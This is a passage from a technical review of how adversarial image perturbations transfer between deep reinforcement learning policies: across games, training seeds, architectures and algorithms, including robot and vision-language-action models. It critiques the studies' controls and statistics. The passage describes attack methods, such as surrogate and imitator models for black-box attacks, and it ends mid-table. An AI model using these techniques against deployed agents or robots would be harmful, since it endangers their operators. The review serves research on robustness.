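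In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on images perturbed with the gradients of a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from these images. This result is expected if transfer depends on shared non-robust features, though five architectures are a small sample. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that non-robust features need not be the only reason perturbations fool networks. Preetum Nakkiran had built perturbations that did not transfer, and a network could not learn a good classifier from them.

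Later work has kept the central finding but revised its interpretation. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones, so the two are less separate than the original account suggests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared networks that learn from labels with networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. Non-robust features were useful only within one way of learning, and perturbations hardly transferred from one to another. The fragile patterns a network picks up therefore depend on the training objective as well as the data.

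Two papers from 2025 attribute the cause to how networks represent features. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, which is called superposition. A perturbation can then slightly change many unrelated features, and these changes can add up to a large change in one that matters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on toy models and an image classifier. It also proposes a different explanation for the relabelling result, in which the perturbations carry overlapping combinations of useful computations.

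*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded on models without superposition, and that models became more vulnerable as their features overlapped more. It argues that attacks transfer because correlations in the data constrain how features overlap, so different models end up with similar overlaps.

These explanations are hard to tell apart from transfer results alone, because under each of them, models trained on similar data would have similar gradients. All of these experiments used classifiers. A comparable test in reinforcement learning would be to train a new policy on perturbed frames, paired with the actions the perturbations induce, and see whether it could play the normal game.

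### Perturbations that carry over to a different game

In a 2022 AAAI paper on shared features, Korkmaz tested the non-robust-feature explanation on Atari policies in another way, asking how far sensitive directions extend beyond one game if they come from what agents learn in their environments.

The agents were trained with a variant of DQN. Korkmaz computed a minimal perturbation from a single random frame of one game, scaled it to a fixed ℓ2 length, and added it to every frame that an agent in another game received. The table gives the impact, averaged over ten episodes, of perturbations made with the elastic-net method.

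| Game being played | Perturbation from the same game | Perturbation from another game | Gaussian noise of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| JamesBond | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| RoadRunner | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| TimePilot | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

In every game, the perturbation from another game did far more harm than noise. When Korkmaz compared all pairs of games, half of the games had at least one perturbation from another game that did at least about as much harm as their own. Harmful perturbations transferred both to and from RoadRunner. The effect depended on the method, since perturbations made with another standard method had a cross-game impact below 0.04 in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot.

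Korkmaz concluded that the sensitive directions belong to the learning environment and not to a particular state, algorithm or network. This conclusion also draws on tests with other DQN variants and with agents trained to resist attacks. Korkmaz also cited as evidence the push towards a single action already described for JamesBond, where 35% of the changed decisions went to one action. In CrazyClimber, 71% of them did.

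### Features of the task, or features of the images?

The harm across games was measured, but the explanation doesn't follow from it as directly as Korkmaz suggests. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's usefulness relative to a set of labels. Pong and CrazyClimber share no labels, and Korkmaz notes that even the numbering of the actions varies from game to game. It isn't obvious why a pattern that predicts a good move in one game would predict one in the other.

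The games have the same frame format and typically show simple shapes on plain backgrounds. Korkmaz's agents also had closely related training methods. Any of these similarities could make the agents sensitive to similar patterns, even if they had learned nothing in common about how to play.

One finding seems to count against the image explanation. Korkmaz, in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of the same work, reports no correlation between how similar two games look and how much harm perturbations did when transferred between them. Similarity was measured by comparing an image-recognition network's responses to the two games' frames. This makes it unlikely that transfer depends on the games' visible resemblance. Preprocessing could still be the reason that perturbations transfer at all, although preprocessing that is the same for every pair of games cannot explain why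 some pairs transfer better than others.

Policies also fail under changes that weren't computed from any policy. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, shifted, rotated and blurred frames slightly. Shifting BankHeist frames by one pixel in each direction had an impact of 0.985, against 0.982 for a perturbation computed from the policy. In JamesBond, a one-pixel shift in a single direction had an impact of 0.87, against 0.45 for the computed perturbation. These changes were about as small as the computed ones by a measure of perceptual similarity, though not necessarily in the ℓ2 norm. The agents are therefore sensitive to many kinds of structured change, so a perturbation from another game doesn't need to exploit a shared concept to do harm.

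A comparison with Gaussian noise doesn't settle the question either. Random noise spreads over all 28,224 dimensions of the input, so its typical cosine with any given gradient is 1/168, or 0.6%. Suppose the gradients of all these agents lie mostly within the same 100 dimensions, because their networks respond to similar smooth shapes. Two unrelated directions within those dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√100, or 10%. If the perturbation is 20 times as long as a white-box attack needs, noise would typically shrink the margin by only 12% of the amount needed to change the action, while a perturbation in an unrelated direction within the 100 dimensions could shrink it by twice the amount needed. Which action gained would be random, but Atari games have up to 18 actions, and a consistent push towards almost any of them can ruin play.

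The figure of 100 dimensions is hypothetical, and Korkmaz's experiments don't measure it. The calculation shows that perturbations can pass a test against noise of equal length even if they share only the kind of pattern they contain.

The shift towards a single action doesn't settle the cause either, since it could come from a useful but fragile feature or simply from adding the same offset to every frame. Korkmaz proves that in a linear policy, under certain conditions, adding enough of one action's weights to the input makes the agent choose that action in every state, while random noise of the same length almost never changes its choices. The proof holds whatever those weights represent.

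Korkmaz's pixel maps contain evidence for both readings. In BankHeist, the ordinary agent was sensitive to the fuel gauge, which matters because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out. In RoadRunner, the most sensitive area was a part of the screen that the agent can't reach. That area might still display something useful, but a network would also probably have learned little there about what to ignore.

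A better control would keep a perturbation's texture but remove its link to the game, for example by shuffling the positions of its patterns while preserving their scale and contrast. Perturbations computed from an untrained network with the same architecture would test whether training matters. If either control did as much harm as a perturbation from another game, shared task features would not be needed to explain the result. The same controls would help in comparisons between seeds, where some of the apparent transfer may be harm that any perturbation with an Atari-like pattern would cause.

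## How well do perturbations transfer between training runs of the same algorithm?

A perturbation computed from one policy usually harms a policy from another run of the same algorithm, but less than a perturbation computed from that second policy would. Experiments published between 2017 and 2023 support this fairly well. They are much weaker evidence of how large the difference is, because most used few policies and some lacked a control for random noise.

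### What a new seed changes

A new seed changes an agent's training data as well as its starting weights, because the agent gathers that data by playing. The seed determines the random moves the agent makes while exploring, and those moves affect which frames it sees, which rewards it finds and how it plays next.

In Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. One DQN may happen to break through the left edge of the wall early in training and score many points while the ball is behind it. The agent will then aim for that gap again, and its replay buffer will fill with frames in which the left column is missing. A DQN with another seed may never open the gap during training. Both may score well, but they will have learned from quite different frames.

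The difference matters for transfer because only the target policy plays the game. The source computes its gradient on the frames the target reaches, and it may have seen few like them. Its preferred action on those frames may be a poor one, in which case FGSM pushes the target away from an action that wasn't correct. As the target plays worse, the game also reaches losing positions that neither policy saw often late in training.

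This account is plausible but untested, since none of the experiments below measured how much the frames seen by two seeds overlap. Inkawhich and colleagues similarly suggested that agents' decision boundaries differ more than classifiers' because agents vary in how they gather data. They offered this as a possible reason why perturbations tailored closely to the source did not transfer better. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, two DQNs learned from the same stored play. Adding a third DQN that gathered its own data could have tested the idea.

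### A same-algorithm baseline on four Atari games

Inkawhich and colleagues released their test in 2019 and presented it at a conference in 2020. They trained DQN and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. As a baseline, they trained a surrogate, another agent of identical design, and used its gradients to perturb every frame the target received. They tested ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits with five values of ε, and averaged the target's reward over ten episodes for each setting.

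They treated the surrogate as an upper bound for attackers who can't reach the game at all and have to train some other kind of model, such as an imitator of the target's choices. The surrogate did serious damage in all four games, for DQN and PPO alike. (The imitator did about as well, so "upper bound" may be too strong a name.)

The experiment confirms that harm carries over to another run, on more recent agents than those of 2017. It can't show what share of the white-box harm survives, because the results appear as curves without numbers and the strongest attack in the comparison uses a surrogate rather than white-box access to the target. Inkawhich and colleagues also don't state how many targets or surrogates they trained per game. If there was one of each, the ten episodes average out luck during play for only one surrogate-target pair, and don't show how another pair would behave.

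To see why the surrogate might work, they drew saliency maps for Seaquest. These maps mark the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. The surrogate's map closely resembled the target's, which suggests the two runs had learned to use the same objects. The resemblance is weaker evidence that their gradients agree, because FGSM depends on the gradient's sign at each pixel. Even if both networks are sensitive to the submarine, brightening a given pixel could favour moving left in one and right in the other.

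### Separating transfer from noise

As a control, Inkawhich and colleagues tested transfer only on agents trained with uniform noise, because such noise alone had lowered the scores of ordinary agents. They attributed this to training on Atari frames, which have none of the grain, shadows or lighting changes of photographs, so agents never learn to ignore them. The noise-trained agents were more robust and played about as well as ordinary ones on clean frames.

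The control measures transfer only between noise-trained agents, and training with noise probably makes a policy smoother. Demontis and colleagues found that smoother classifiers are harder to fool but that perturbations crafted on them transfer better. Transfer between noise-trained agents may therefore be higher or lower than between ordinary agents, and it is hard to predict which.

Another option is to keep ordinary agents and subtract the harm that noise does. With R for the target's average return under each condition at the same ε, the share of the white-box effect that survives the change of seed is

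share = (R_noise − R_transfer) / (R_noise − R_white-box)

Suppose a Pong policy has a return of 20 on clean frames, 4 under noise, −2 under a perturbation transferred from another seed and −21 under a white-box attack. The transferred perturbation has 54% (22/41) of the white-box effect when measured from the clean return, but only 24% (6/25) when measured from the return under noise, because noise alone causes 16 of the 22 points of lost return.

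The noise should also have the same ℓ2 length as the perturbation. FGSM moves nearly every input by the full ε, so its perturbations have a length of about ε√d, where d is the number of inputs. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a length of about ε√(d/3), only about 58% of that. Adding ε or −ε to each input at random would be a fairer comparison.

How much the random-noise control matters depends on ε. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested DQN, PPO and A2C agents on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Random noise with an ε of up to 0.01 caused no significant drop in return, while FGSM computed from the target cut the return by up to 100%. Kos and Song had also found that A3C agents on Pong tolerated noise of up to 0.02. These results seem to conflict with those of Inkawhich and colleagues, but their noise may have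 been larger, as their illustration of a perturbed Pong frame uses an ε of 0.03. Differences in training could also explain the conflict.

The harm at an ε of a few thousandths in the 2017 cross-seed results is therefore probably real transfer. This is less clear at larger ε, where transferred perturbations did more of their damage. The lack of noise controls is unlikely to have reversed the ranking of white-box, cross-seed and cross-algorithm attacks, because noise harms a given target equally whichever policy is the source. It would, however, make transferred perturbations look closer to white-box ones than they are.

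### A driving simulator and two simulated robots

Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the cross-seed test beyond Atari. They trained DQN on two Atari games, Pong and the racing game Enduro, and on the driving simulator TORCS. For two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, they used DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as the force applied at a joint. One of their attacks computed FGSM perturbations from a separately trained policy with the same network structure as the target, with ε set to 0.005 or 0.01 on the Atari games and robots and to 0.05 or 0.1 on TORCS.

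On TORCS, the transferred perturbations harmed the target, but less than an attack that estimated the target's own gradient. That attack doesn't need the target's weights. It changes one pixel at a time, up and then down, and records how the target's output responds, which takes 84 × 84 × 2 = 14,112 queries per frame. Since it approximates a white-box attack, its advantage over transfer suggests that a change of seed makes transferred perturbations less effective in driving as well as in Atari games.

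Random noise probably does not explain the harm. On TORCS, Xiao and colleagues drew one random perturbation and added it to all later frames, and it was not effective at either value of ε. This is a useful but imperfect control for perturbations that change with every frame. For Pong, both values of ε are in the range where Tekgul and Marchal later found noise to be harmless. Neither study settles whether noise explains the harm to the robots.

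Xiao and colleagues present the rewards in plots, with no breakdown by source and target.

### Perturbations made to fail on other runs

If transfer between seeds is incomplete, some perturbations should work on one policy but hardly at all on policies trained from other seeds. *FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) searches for such perturbations and uses them as fingerprints to recognise stolen policies. A fingerprint should push a stolen copy into the same wrong actions as the original, while an independently trained policy should respond differently.

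The fingerprinting study trained one original policy for each combination of algorithm (A2C, DQN or PPO) and game (Pong or Ms. Pac-Man), six in all. For each original, it trained five more policies with the same network and algorithm. Each fingerprint is a single mask with an ε of 0.05, which the verifier adds to every frame for 40 steps. To find each mask, the study raised the original's loss while keeping the loss of the other five policies low, using frames where those five would have chosen the same action as the original.

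Action agreement, the share of steps at which two policies choose the same action on the same masked frames, was close to 1 between an original policy and its exact copy. It averaged less than 0.5 between an original and the separately trained policies in every case. One or two masks occasionally produced agreement above 0.5 with an independent policy, even though the two policies behaved differently on clean frames.

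This shows that a run can have weaknesses that other runs don't share, but not how common they are, because the search favoured masks that would not transfer. Tekgul and Asokan also ran the search without the parts that suppress transfer, to test whether a dishonest owner could make masks that would "prove" ownership of someone else's policy. The source was whichever of the five additional policies played most like the original. The table gives the agreement with the original and the average agreement with the remaining policies.

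| Game and algorithm | Original, ε = 0.05 | Original, ε = 0.5 | Remaining policies, ε = 0.05 | Remaining policies, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Pong, DQN | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Pong, PPO | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, A2C | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Transfer depends heavily on the target policy. With DQN on Pong, masks from the same source had an agreement of 0.37 with one policy and 0.01 with the others. All of these policies get the highest possible score, so keeping only high-scoring policies, as Huang and colleagues did, doesn't make them similar in the way that matters for transfer. Similar play may help, since the original was also the policy closest to the source in behaviour, but the Ms. Pac-Man row shows the opposite.

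Agreement in individual episodes is also almost all-or-nothing, which the averages don't show. For A2C on Pong, the mean agreement of 0.45 has a standard deviation of 0.47 over ten episodes, close to the maximum of 0.50 for a quantity between 0 and 1 with that mean. So in most episodes, the two policies must have chosen the same action either at nearly every step or at almost none.

Multiplying ε by ten barely changed agreement for DQN on Pong. For PPO on Pong, it raised agreement with the original policy from 0.56 to 0.78, but the average for the remaining policies fell from 0.56 to 0.52. Tekgul and Asokan conclude that perturbations transfer more readily between PPO policies than between those of the other two algorithms, but they don't test why.

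A mask can cause a large loss of return even when agreement is low. If it makes the source always move up and the target always move down, their agreement is 0 and both lose. Agreement can also be high without any transfer, if the two policies would have picked the same action anyway or if any strong disturbance makes both fall back on one action. The table has no row for a random mask, and an ε of 0.05 is five times the largest noise that Tekgul and Marchal tested on Atari games.

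Tekgul and Asokan also tested copies of each policy, which they trained for up to 200 more episodes at a much lower learning rate instead of starting from a new seed. On Pong, agreement between the original and its altered copy was between 0.88 and 0.94, with no loss of return. For A2C on Ms. Pac-Man, it fell from 0.82 after 50 episodes to 0.75 after 100 and 0.62 after 200, also with no loss of return, although results varied widely between masks. A policy's weaknesses appear to carry over much better to a copy trained further than to a policy trained separately with the same algorithm.

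### How many policies a sound estimate needs

Runs of one algorithm can differ a lot even without an attack. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained ten TRPO agents on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, and split them into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly.

Differences in clean score between training runs affect any measure of transfer, because a policy can lose only the return it had. Suppose two Breakout policies score 400 and 100 on clean frames, and perturbations from the same source policy reduce both scores to 50. The losses are 350 and 50 points, or 88% and 50% of the clean scores. Both the raw loss and the percentage loss depend on the training seed.

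The harm measured for one source and one target also varies because some sources produce better perturbations, some targets are more fragile, some pairs happen to match well, and episodes differ. Let σ_S, σ_T, σ_P and σ_E be the standard deviations from these causes. If *n* policies all serve as both source and target, and every ordered pair plays *m* episodes, the variance of the average harm is roughly

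σ_S²/n + σ_T²/n + σ_P²/(n(n − 1)) + σ_E²/(n(n − 1)m)

More policies reduce every term in the formula, while more episodes reduce only the last. The formula ignores any link between how good a policy is as a source and how fragile it is as a target, which would add or subtract another term that shrinks with n.

For illustration, the standard deviations could be 0.15, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 on the impact scale, where 1 is the worst possible play. These values are invented because the real ones were not reported for the experiments above.

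| Policies trained | Ordered pairs | Standard error, 10 episodes per pair | Standard error, 100 episodes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 380 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Huang and colleagues kept at most three policies for any game and algorithm. With three policies, an average impact of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Playing ten times as many episodes would hardly narrow that range, but using ten policies would narrow it to roughly 0.34 to 0.66.

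Treating pairs that share a policy as independent experiments makes an estimate look more precise than it is. With five policies and 20 pairs, it would give a standard error of 0.06 instead of 0.11. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends reporting intervals, obtained by resampling training runs, instead of single averages. For transfer, the natural unit to resample is the policy, together with every pair it belongs to.

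The number of episodes matters when measuring a single pair of policies if the attack only partly succeeds. Tekgul and Marchal ran white-box FGSM on a Pong agent trained to resist perturbations. At an ε of 0.02, its mean return over ten episodes was −14.6 with a standard deviation of 8.8, a standard error of 2.8 points. At 0.05, it lost every episode 21 to 0. Ten episodes are least adequate at intermediate values of ε, where transfer between seeds is also easiest to distinguish from a white-box attack.

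Ten policies would be a reasonable target for one game and one algorithm. With ten episodes for each policy or pair, each value of ε would require 900 episodes for the 90 ordered pairs, 100 for white-box attacks and 100 for noise. Five values of ε would require 5,500 episodes, plus 100 clean ones. Training would take more machine time than running these episodes. Huang and colleagues needed one and a half to two days to train a TRPO or A3C policy, so ten policies would take 15 to 20 machine-days.

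The results would fit in a ten-by-ten matrix, with source policies as rows, target policies as columns and white-box attacks on the diagonal. High values across a row would mean that perturbations made using that policy work well on the others, and high values down a column would mean that the target policy is fragile. Huang, Inkawhich, Xiao and their colleagues all published curves or plots instead. Tekgul and Asokan come closest to a matrix by separating one target from the average of the rest. The 2025 and 2026 transfer results for imitation-learning robots and Dreamer agents compare different algorithms or variants, so they don't isolate the effect of the seed.

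## Do perturbations transfer to a different network architecture?

The cross-seed experiments gave the source and target policies the same layers. An attacker who doesn't know the target's layers has to guess them, and a wrong guess might weaken the perturbation. Two experiments on Atari agents, from 2019 and 2022, found that perturbations still did harm, but neither changed only the network.

### One direction added to four Double DQN agents

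Korkmaz compared architectures with the same procedure as in the tests between games. It adds one perturbation *v*, computed from a random frame and rescaled to a fixed ℓ2 length κ, to every observation s′ᵢ that the target receives:

s*ᵢ = s′ᵢ + κ · v / ‖v‖₂

The source was a Double DQN agent with a dueling network and prioritised replay, and the game was Pong. Double DQN is a version of DQN in which one copy of the network picks the best next action and another estimates its value, which reduces overestimation. Prioritised replay makes the agent train more often on stored moments that it predicted badly. A dueling network splits into two branches after its convolutional layers. One estimates the value V(s) of the state and the other the advantage A(s, a) of each action, and the network combines them as

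Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − meanₐ′ A(s, a′)

The table gives the impact of the perturbations, and of Gaussian noise of the same length, on four target agents, where 1 means the worst possible play.

| Target agent | Difference from the source | Gaussian noise | Direction from Pong | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | network and replay | 0.002 | 1.0 | 0.995 |
| with prioritised replay | network | 0.075 | 1.0 | 0.985 |
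| with dueling network | replay | 0.036 | 1.0 | 0.966 |
| with both | neither | 0.041 | 1.0 | 0.981 |

Korkmaz concludes that the four variants have the same non-robust features, and that these don't depend on the architecture. The harm is clearly not an effect of noise, but the test is too weak to support the rest of the conclusion.

Only two of the four targets have a different network from the source. Prioritised replay changes which stored experiences the agent learns from but does not change the network's layers. All four targets learn action values.

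The dueling network is also a smaller change than it seems. The state value V(s) and the mean advantage are the same for every action, so they cancel when the agent compares two actions: Q(s, a*) − Q(s, b) = A(s, a*) − A(s, b). In the standard design, the path from the pixels to the chosen action therefore runs through convolutional layers, a dense layer and one output per action, as in an ordinary DQN. The value branch affects the choice only by shaping the shared convolutional layers during training.

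Pong also leaves no room to detect a loss of transfer. In Korkmaz's main experiments, every kind of computed perturbation had an impact between 0.946 and 1.0 on ordinary Pong agents. In the architecture test, even a direction from a policy for another game had an impact of at least 0.966, which is within about 1.4 points of the maximum on Pong's 42-point scale. If changing the game reduces the impact so little, a perturbation could lose much of its effect on the action margins when transferred between architectures, and the target would still lose 21 to 0. Among the Pong results, only an agent trained to resist attacks kept a substantial part of its score, with an impact of 0.659 for a direction from another game.

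Korkmaz ran the architecture comparison only on Pong and gives no error bars for it. TimePilot would have been more informative, since directions from the same game and from another game both had impacts well below 1 there. Another option would be to lower κ until the impact on each target fell to about 0.5, and then compare the values of κ.

The four impacts of 1.0 also don't mean the agents responded in the same way, since two Pong agents can lose every point by making opposite moves.

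### Source models that don't play the game

Inkawhich and colleagues changed the source model much more. They assumed an attacker who can watch the target play but can't access the game, and so can't train another agent. The attacker instead trains some other model on what it sees and uses that model to compute perturbations.

| Source model | Output | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | a probability for each action | the action the target takes |
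| Value estimator | one number | the discounted reward the target goes on to collect |
| Next-frame predictor | an image | the next preprocessed frame |

The imitator has the small network that Mnih and colleagues designed in 2013, which has two convolutional layers. The DQN targets follow the larger 2015 design, which has three. With the standard layer sizes and six actions, the imitator has about 0.7 million weights and each target about 1.7 million. The value estimator has the same layers as the imitator but a single output. The next-frame predictor is a scaled-down version of an earlier video-prediction network, which worked with full-colour frames instead of preprocessed ones.

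Inkawhich and colleagues trained these models for 2.5 million steps on states recorded from the target's play. They used batches of 100,000 states and replaced each batch after 30 passes. At 64 states per step, that comes to about 53 batches, or 5.3 million states.

FGSM needs a "correct" output to push away from. For the imitator, as for an ordinary policy, this is the action it rates as most probable. The other two models predict numbers, and their losses do not include the target's actions. If the attack took either model's own prediction as correct, the loss and its gradient would both be zero, so Inkawhich and colleagues use the prediction plus a small constant instead. If the constant is positive, raising the loss lowers the prediction, so the perturbation makes a position look less valuable to the value estimator. For the next-frame predictor, it would make the predicted frame darker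 overall.

Perturbations from the imitator did about as much harm as those from a surrogate, a separately trained agent of the same design as the target. This held in all four games and for both DQN and PPO targets. The value estimator generally needed a larger ε to match them. The next-frame predictor was weaker than both the imitator and the surrogate, except in Breakout, where it came close to them. (All the targets were the noise-trained agents of the cross-seed comparison.)

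To explain the exception, Inkawhich and colleagues point out that Breakout is deterministic. The next frame depends on the current frame and the agent's move, so a model that predicts the next frame well has implicitly learned the agent's policy. In Pong, the predictor also has to learn how the opponent's paddle will move. This explanation fits the results, but they proposed it afterward and based it on one game.

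The imitator's success suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know the target's layers. The imitator's smaller network may still have weakened the attack, since two advantages over the surrogate could have made up for the loss. The imitator learned from the target's own frames, whereas the surrogate gathered its own experience, and its labels were the target's own choices. Training a second imitator with the target's layers on the same recordings would isolate the effect of the architecture.

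The next-frame predictor differs from the target in its layers, output and objective, so its weaker results can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

### Is a similar input gradient enough?

Earlier work on classifiers attributed transfer to similar decision boundaries. Inkawhich and colleagues argue that this asks for too much, since the value estimator and the next-frame predictor don't choose between actions and so have no such boundaries. On their account, a good source model M is one whose input gradient has the same shape as that of the target T. In symbols, it would minimise

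(1/N) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓJ_M(xᵢ) − c · ∇ₓJ_T(xᵢ)‖

over N inputs. The constant c is there because only the direction of the gradient matters, not its size. An attacker can't compute this quantity without the target's gradients, so it describes what the attacker is hoping for. Inkawhich and colleagues expect a model to come close to it if its task is related to the target's.

For small perturbations, the claim that a similar gradient is enough follows almost directly from the margin formula for FGSM, in which the effect depends on how closely the signs of the two gradients match. The open question is how similar the gradients of different networks are, and Inkawhich and colleagues didn't measure that with cosine similarity or the share of matching signs.

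The evidence is visual, and most of it comes from saliency maps for Seaquest. Of the three models, the imitator had the map most like the target's. The value estimator was less sensitive to the submarine and more sensitive to the objects around it, which are the source of future reward. The next-frame predictor responded to anything that moves, including the fish and divers that also matter to the target. In Pong, the ℓ2 perturbations from the imitator and the value estimator looked much like the surrogate's, while the predictor's were spread more widely around the ball and paddles.

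The policies rank in the same order by resemblance to the target and by harm, which supports the gradient account. But the maps don't show whether the signs of the gradients agree. The imitator is also closest to the target in its output and its training labels, so the same order would appear if transfer depended on the policies choosing the same actions.

### Deeper, recurrent and transformer policies

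All of these Atari agents have small convolutional networks that take the last four frames as input. Many newer agents have deeper networks, a recurrent memory that carries information from step to step, or a transformer, which weighs a whole sequence of past inputs at once. No published test appears to train such networks with the same reinforcement learning algorithm on the same task and measure transfer between them.

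The closest recent experiment in reinforcement learning keeps the architecture fixed. *ARB4WM* measured transfer between four Dreamer-family agents that share a recurrent design and model size but learn to represent images differently. The reported drops of about 0.55 to 0.77 are also hard to interpret as transfer. The paper measures drops from a perfect score of 1,000 instead of the agent's clean score, so an agent that scores 860 without an attack already shows a drop of 0.14. The transfer test also has no random-noise baseline. In the paper's white-box tests, agents under random noise had average drops of 0.18 to 0.40 over ten control tasks.

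*ARB4WM* gives a reason to expect recurrent targets to behave differently. One of its white-box attacks left the agents with 0.69 to 0.76 of the maximum score, averaged over perturbation sizes, when it covered the first half of each episode, and 0.78 to 0.83 when it covered the second half. The early perturbations may have corrupted the agents' memory, though they also had more of the episode left to affect. A weak transferred perturbation might build up in memory in the same way, or clean information from earlier frames might correct it.

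*CIVA* (2026) attacked DreamerV3, a recurrent agent, on Pong and two other tasks, but only with access to the agent's own weights. It used an ε of 24/255 (about 0.094) and found that much smaller perturbations barely affected the agent. Huang and colleagues often halved the return of small convolutional policies at an ε of 0.001. The attacks and input formats differ, so the gap may not come from the architecture. Still, it suggests that a perturbation large enough to defeat a small Atari network may be too small to harm a recurrent one, even if both are sensitive to perturbations in the same directions.

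The most direct comparison of network types comes from robot policies that learn from demonstrations. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* computed one fixed perturbation per source policy, with an ε of 0.0625, and added it to every camera image. The table gives the target's success rate at moving a soda can into a bin, so lower numbers mean more harm. When the source and target are the same type, they are separately trained policies. The table omits a fifth type of policy that rarely succeeded at this task.

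| Source of the perturbation | Plain network | Recurrent (LSTM) | Diffusion | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Plain network | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Diffusion | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Transformer | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Perturbations from a plain network harmed the recurrent policy as much as those from another recurrent policy did, and perturbations from a diffusion policy, which produces actions by removing noise in steps, harmed it more. The plain network's perturbations harmed the transformer hardly more than noise did, but those from another transformer cut its success rate to 0.30. On the harder task of fitting a square nut onto a rod, the transformer's success rate was 0.68 under noise, 0.47 under the plain network's perturbations and 0.10 under another transformer's.

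These results suggest that a mismatched architecture can greatly reduce transfer for some pairs and not reduce it at all for others. They don't isolate the effect of architecture, because each type of policy also has its own training loss. All of the policies process images with the same design of 18-layer convolutional network, which may explain much of their shared sensitivity. The paper leaves open whether transfer comes from shared visual features, similar architectures, similar losses or similar behaviour. Success rates also varied a lot between seeds, with standard deviations of up to 0.32 in the table.

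Tests on large transformers use a different kind of attack, visible patches that cover part of the image. The targets are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), the most challenging case is transfer to entirely different models, such as π0, rather than to fine-tuned variants of the source model. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) found that patches from the strongest earlier method caused failure in only 37.53% of attempts on average on models other than the source. The paper's own patches did much better, so the low figure partly reflects the earlier method. Neither result shows how well a small change spread over the whole image would transfer.

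Some papers nevertheless treat transfer between architectures as established. Wu and colleagues describe transfer across "heterogeneous DRL architectures", but the study they cite compares DQN, A2C and PPO, which are learning algorithms. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that attacks on an LSTM policy carry over easily to one without memory. It supports this with a citation and leaves its own transfer tests, which would vary the learning algorithm, to future work.

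A direct test would train several policies of each network type with one algorithm, such as PPO, on a game where the scores don't saturate. The drop in transfer between policies of the same type would be due to the seed, and any further drop between types would be due to the architecture. A recurrent source's gradient depends on its memory as well as the current frame, so the attacker has to run the source alongside the target and choose whether to feed it the clean frames or the perturbed ones.

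## How much is lost when the learning algorithm changes?

Huang and colleagues (2017) ranked cross-algorithm transfer below cross-seed transfer, but their ranking doesn't measure how much of an attack's impact is lost when the algorithm changes. Measuring that loss requires comparing three attacks on the same target: a white-box attack, one transferred from another seed of the same algorithm, and one transferred from a different algorithm. Suppose the impact on a PPO policy is 0.9 under the white-box attack, 0.6 when the source is another PPO policy, and 0.45 when the source is an A2C policy. Changing the seed reduces the impact by 0.3, and changing the algorithm reduces it by a further 0.15. Without the second PPO policy, an experimenter would attribute the whole drop of 0.45 to the algorithm.

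A2C and PPO both learn a policy directly, so a fourth measurement is needed to find how much impact is lost when the algorithm family changes. If a DQN source had an impact of 0.3 on the same PPO policy, the change of family would account for a further loss of 0.15. No experiment since 2017 appears to have made all four measurements on the same targets, and most have used a source and target from the same family.

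### From Double DQN to a version trained to resist attacks

In the 2022 paper on adding one fixed direction to every frame, Korkmaz also attacked agents trained with state-adversarial Double DQN (SA-DDQN), which Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed in 2020 to make agents resist observation perturbations. SA-DDQN adds a penalty to the usual DQN loss when a small change to the pixels could make another action's Q-value exceed the preferred action's. It still learns action values, so the source and target belong to the same algorithm family, although Korkmaz calls the test "algorithm independent".

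Korkmaz computed the directions from ordinary Double DQN agents and added them to the frames that the SA-DDQN agents received. The table gives the impact on the SA-DDQN agents, alongside the impact on ordinary agents of directions computed from their own networks. The ordinary agents have two figures because Korkmaz used both the elastic-net method and the Carlini–Wagner method, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the chosen action.

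| Game | Ordinary agent, own direction (elastic-net) | Ordinary agent, own direction (Carlini–Wagner) | SA-DDQN, direction from the same game | SA-DDQN, direction from another game | SA-DDQN, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
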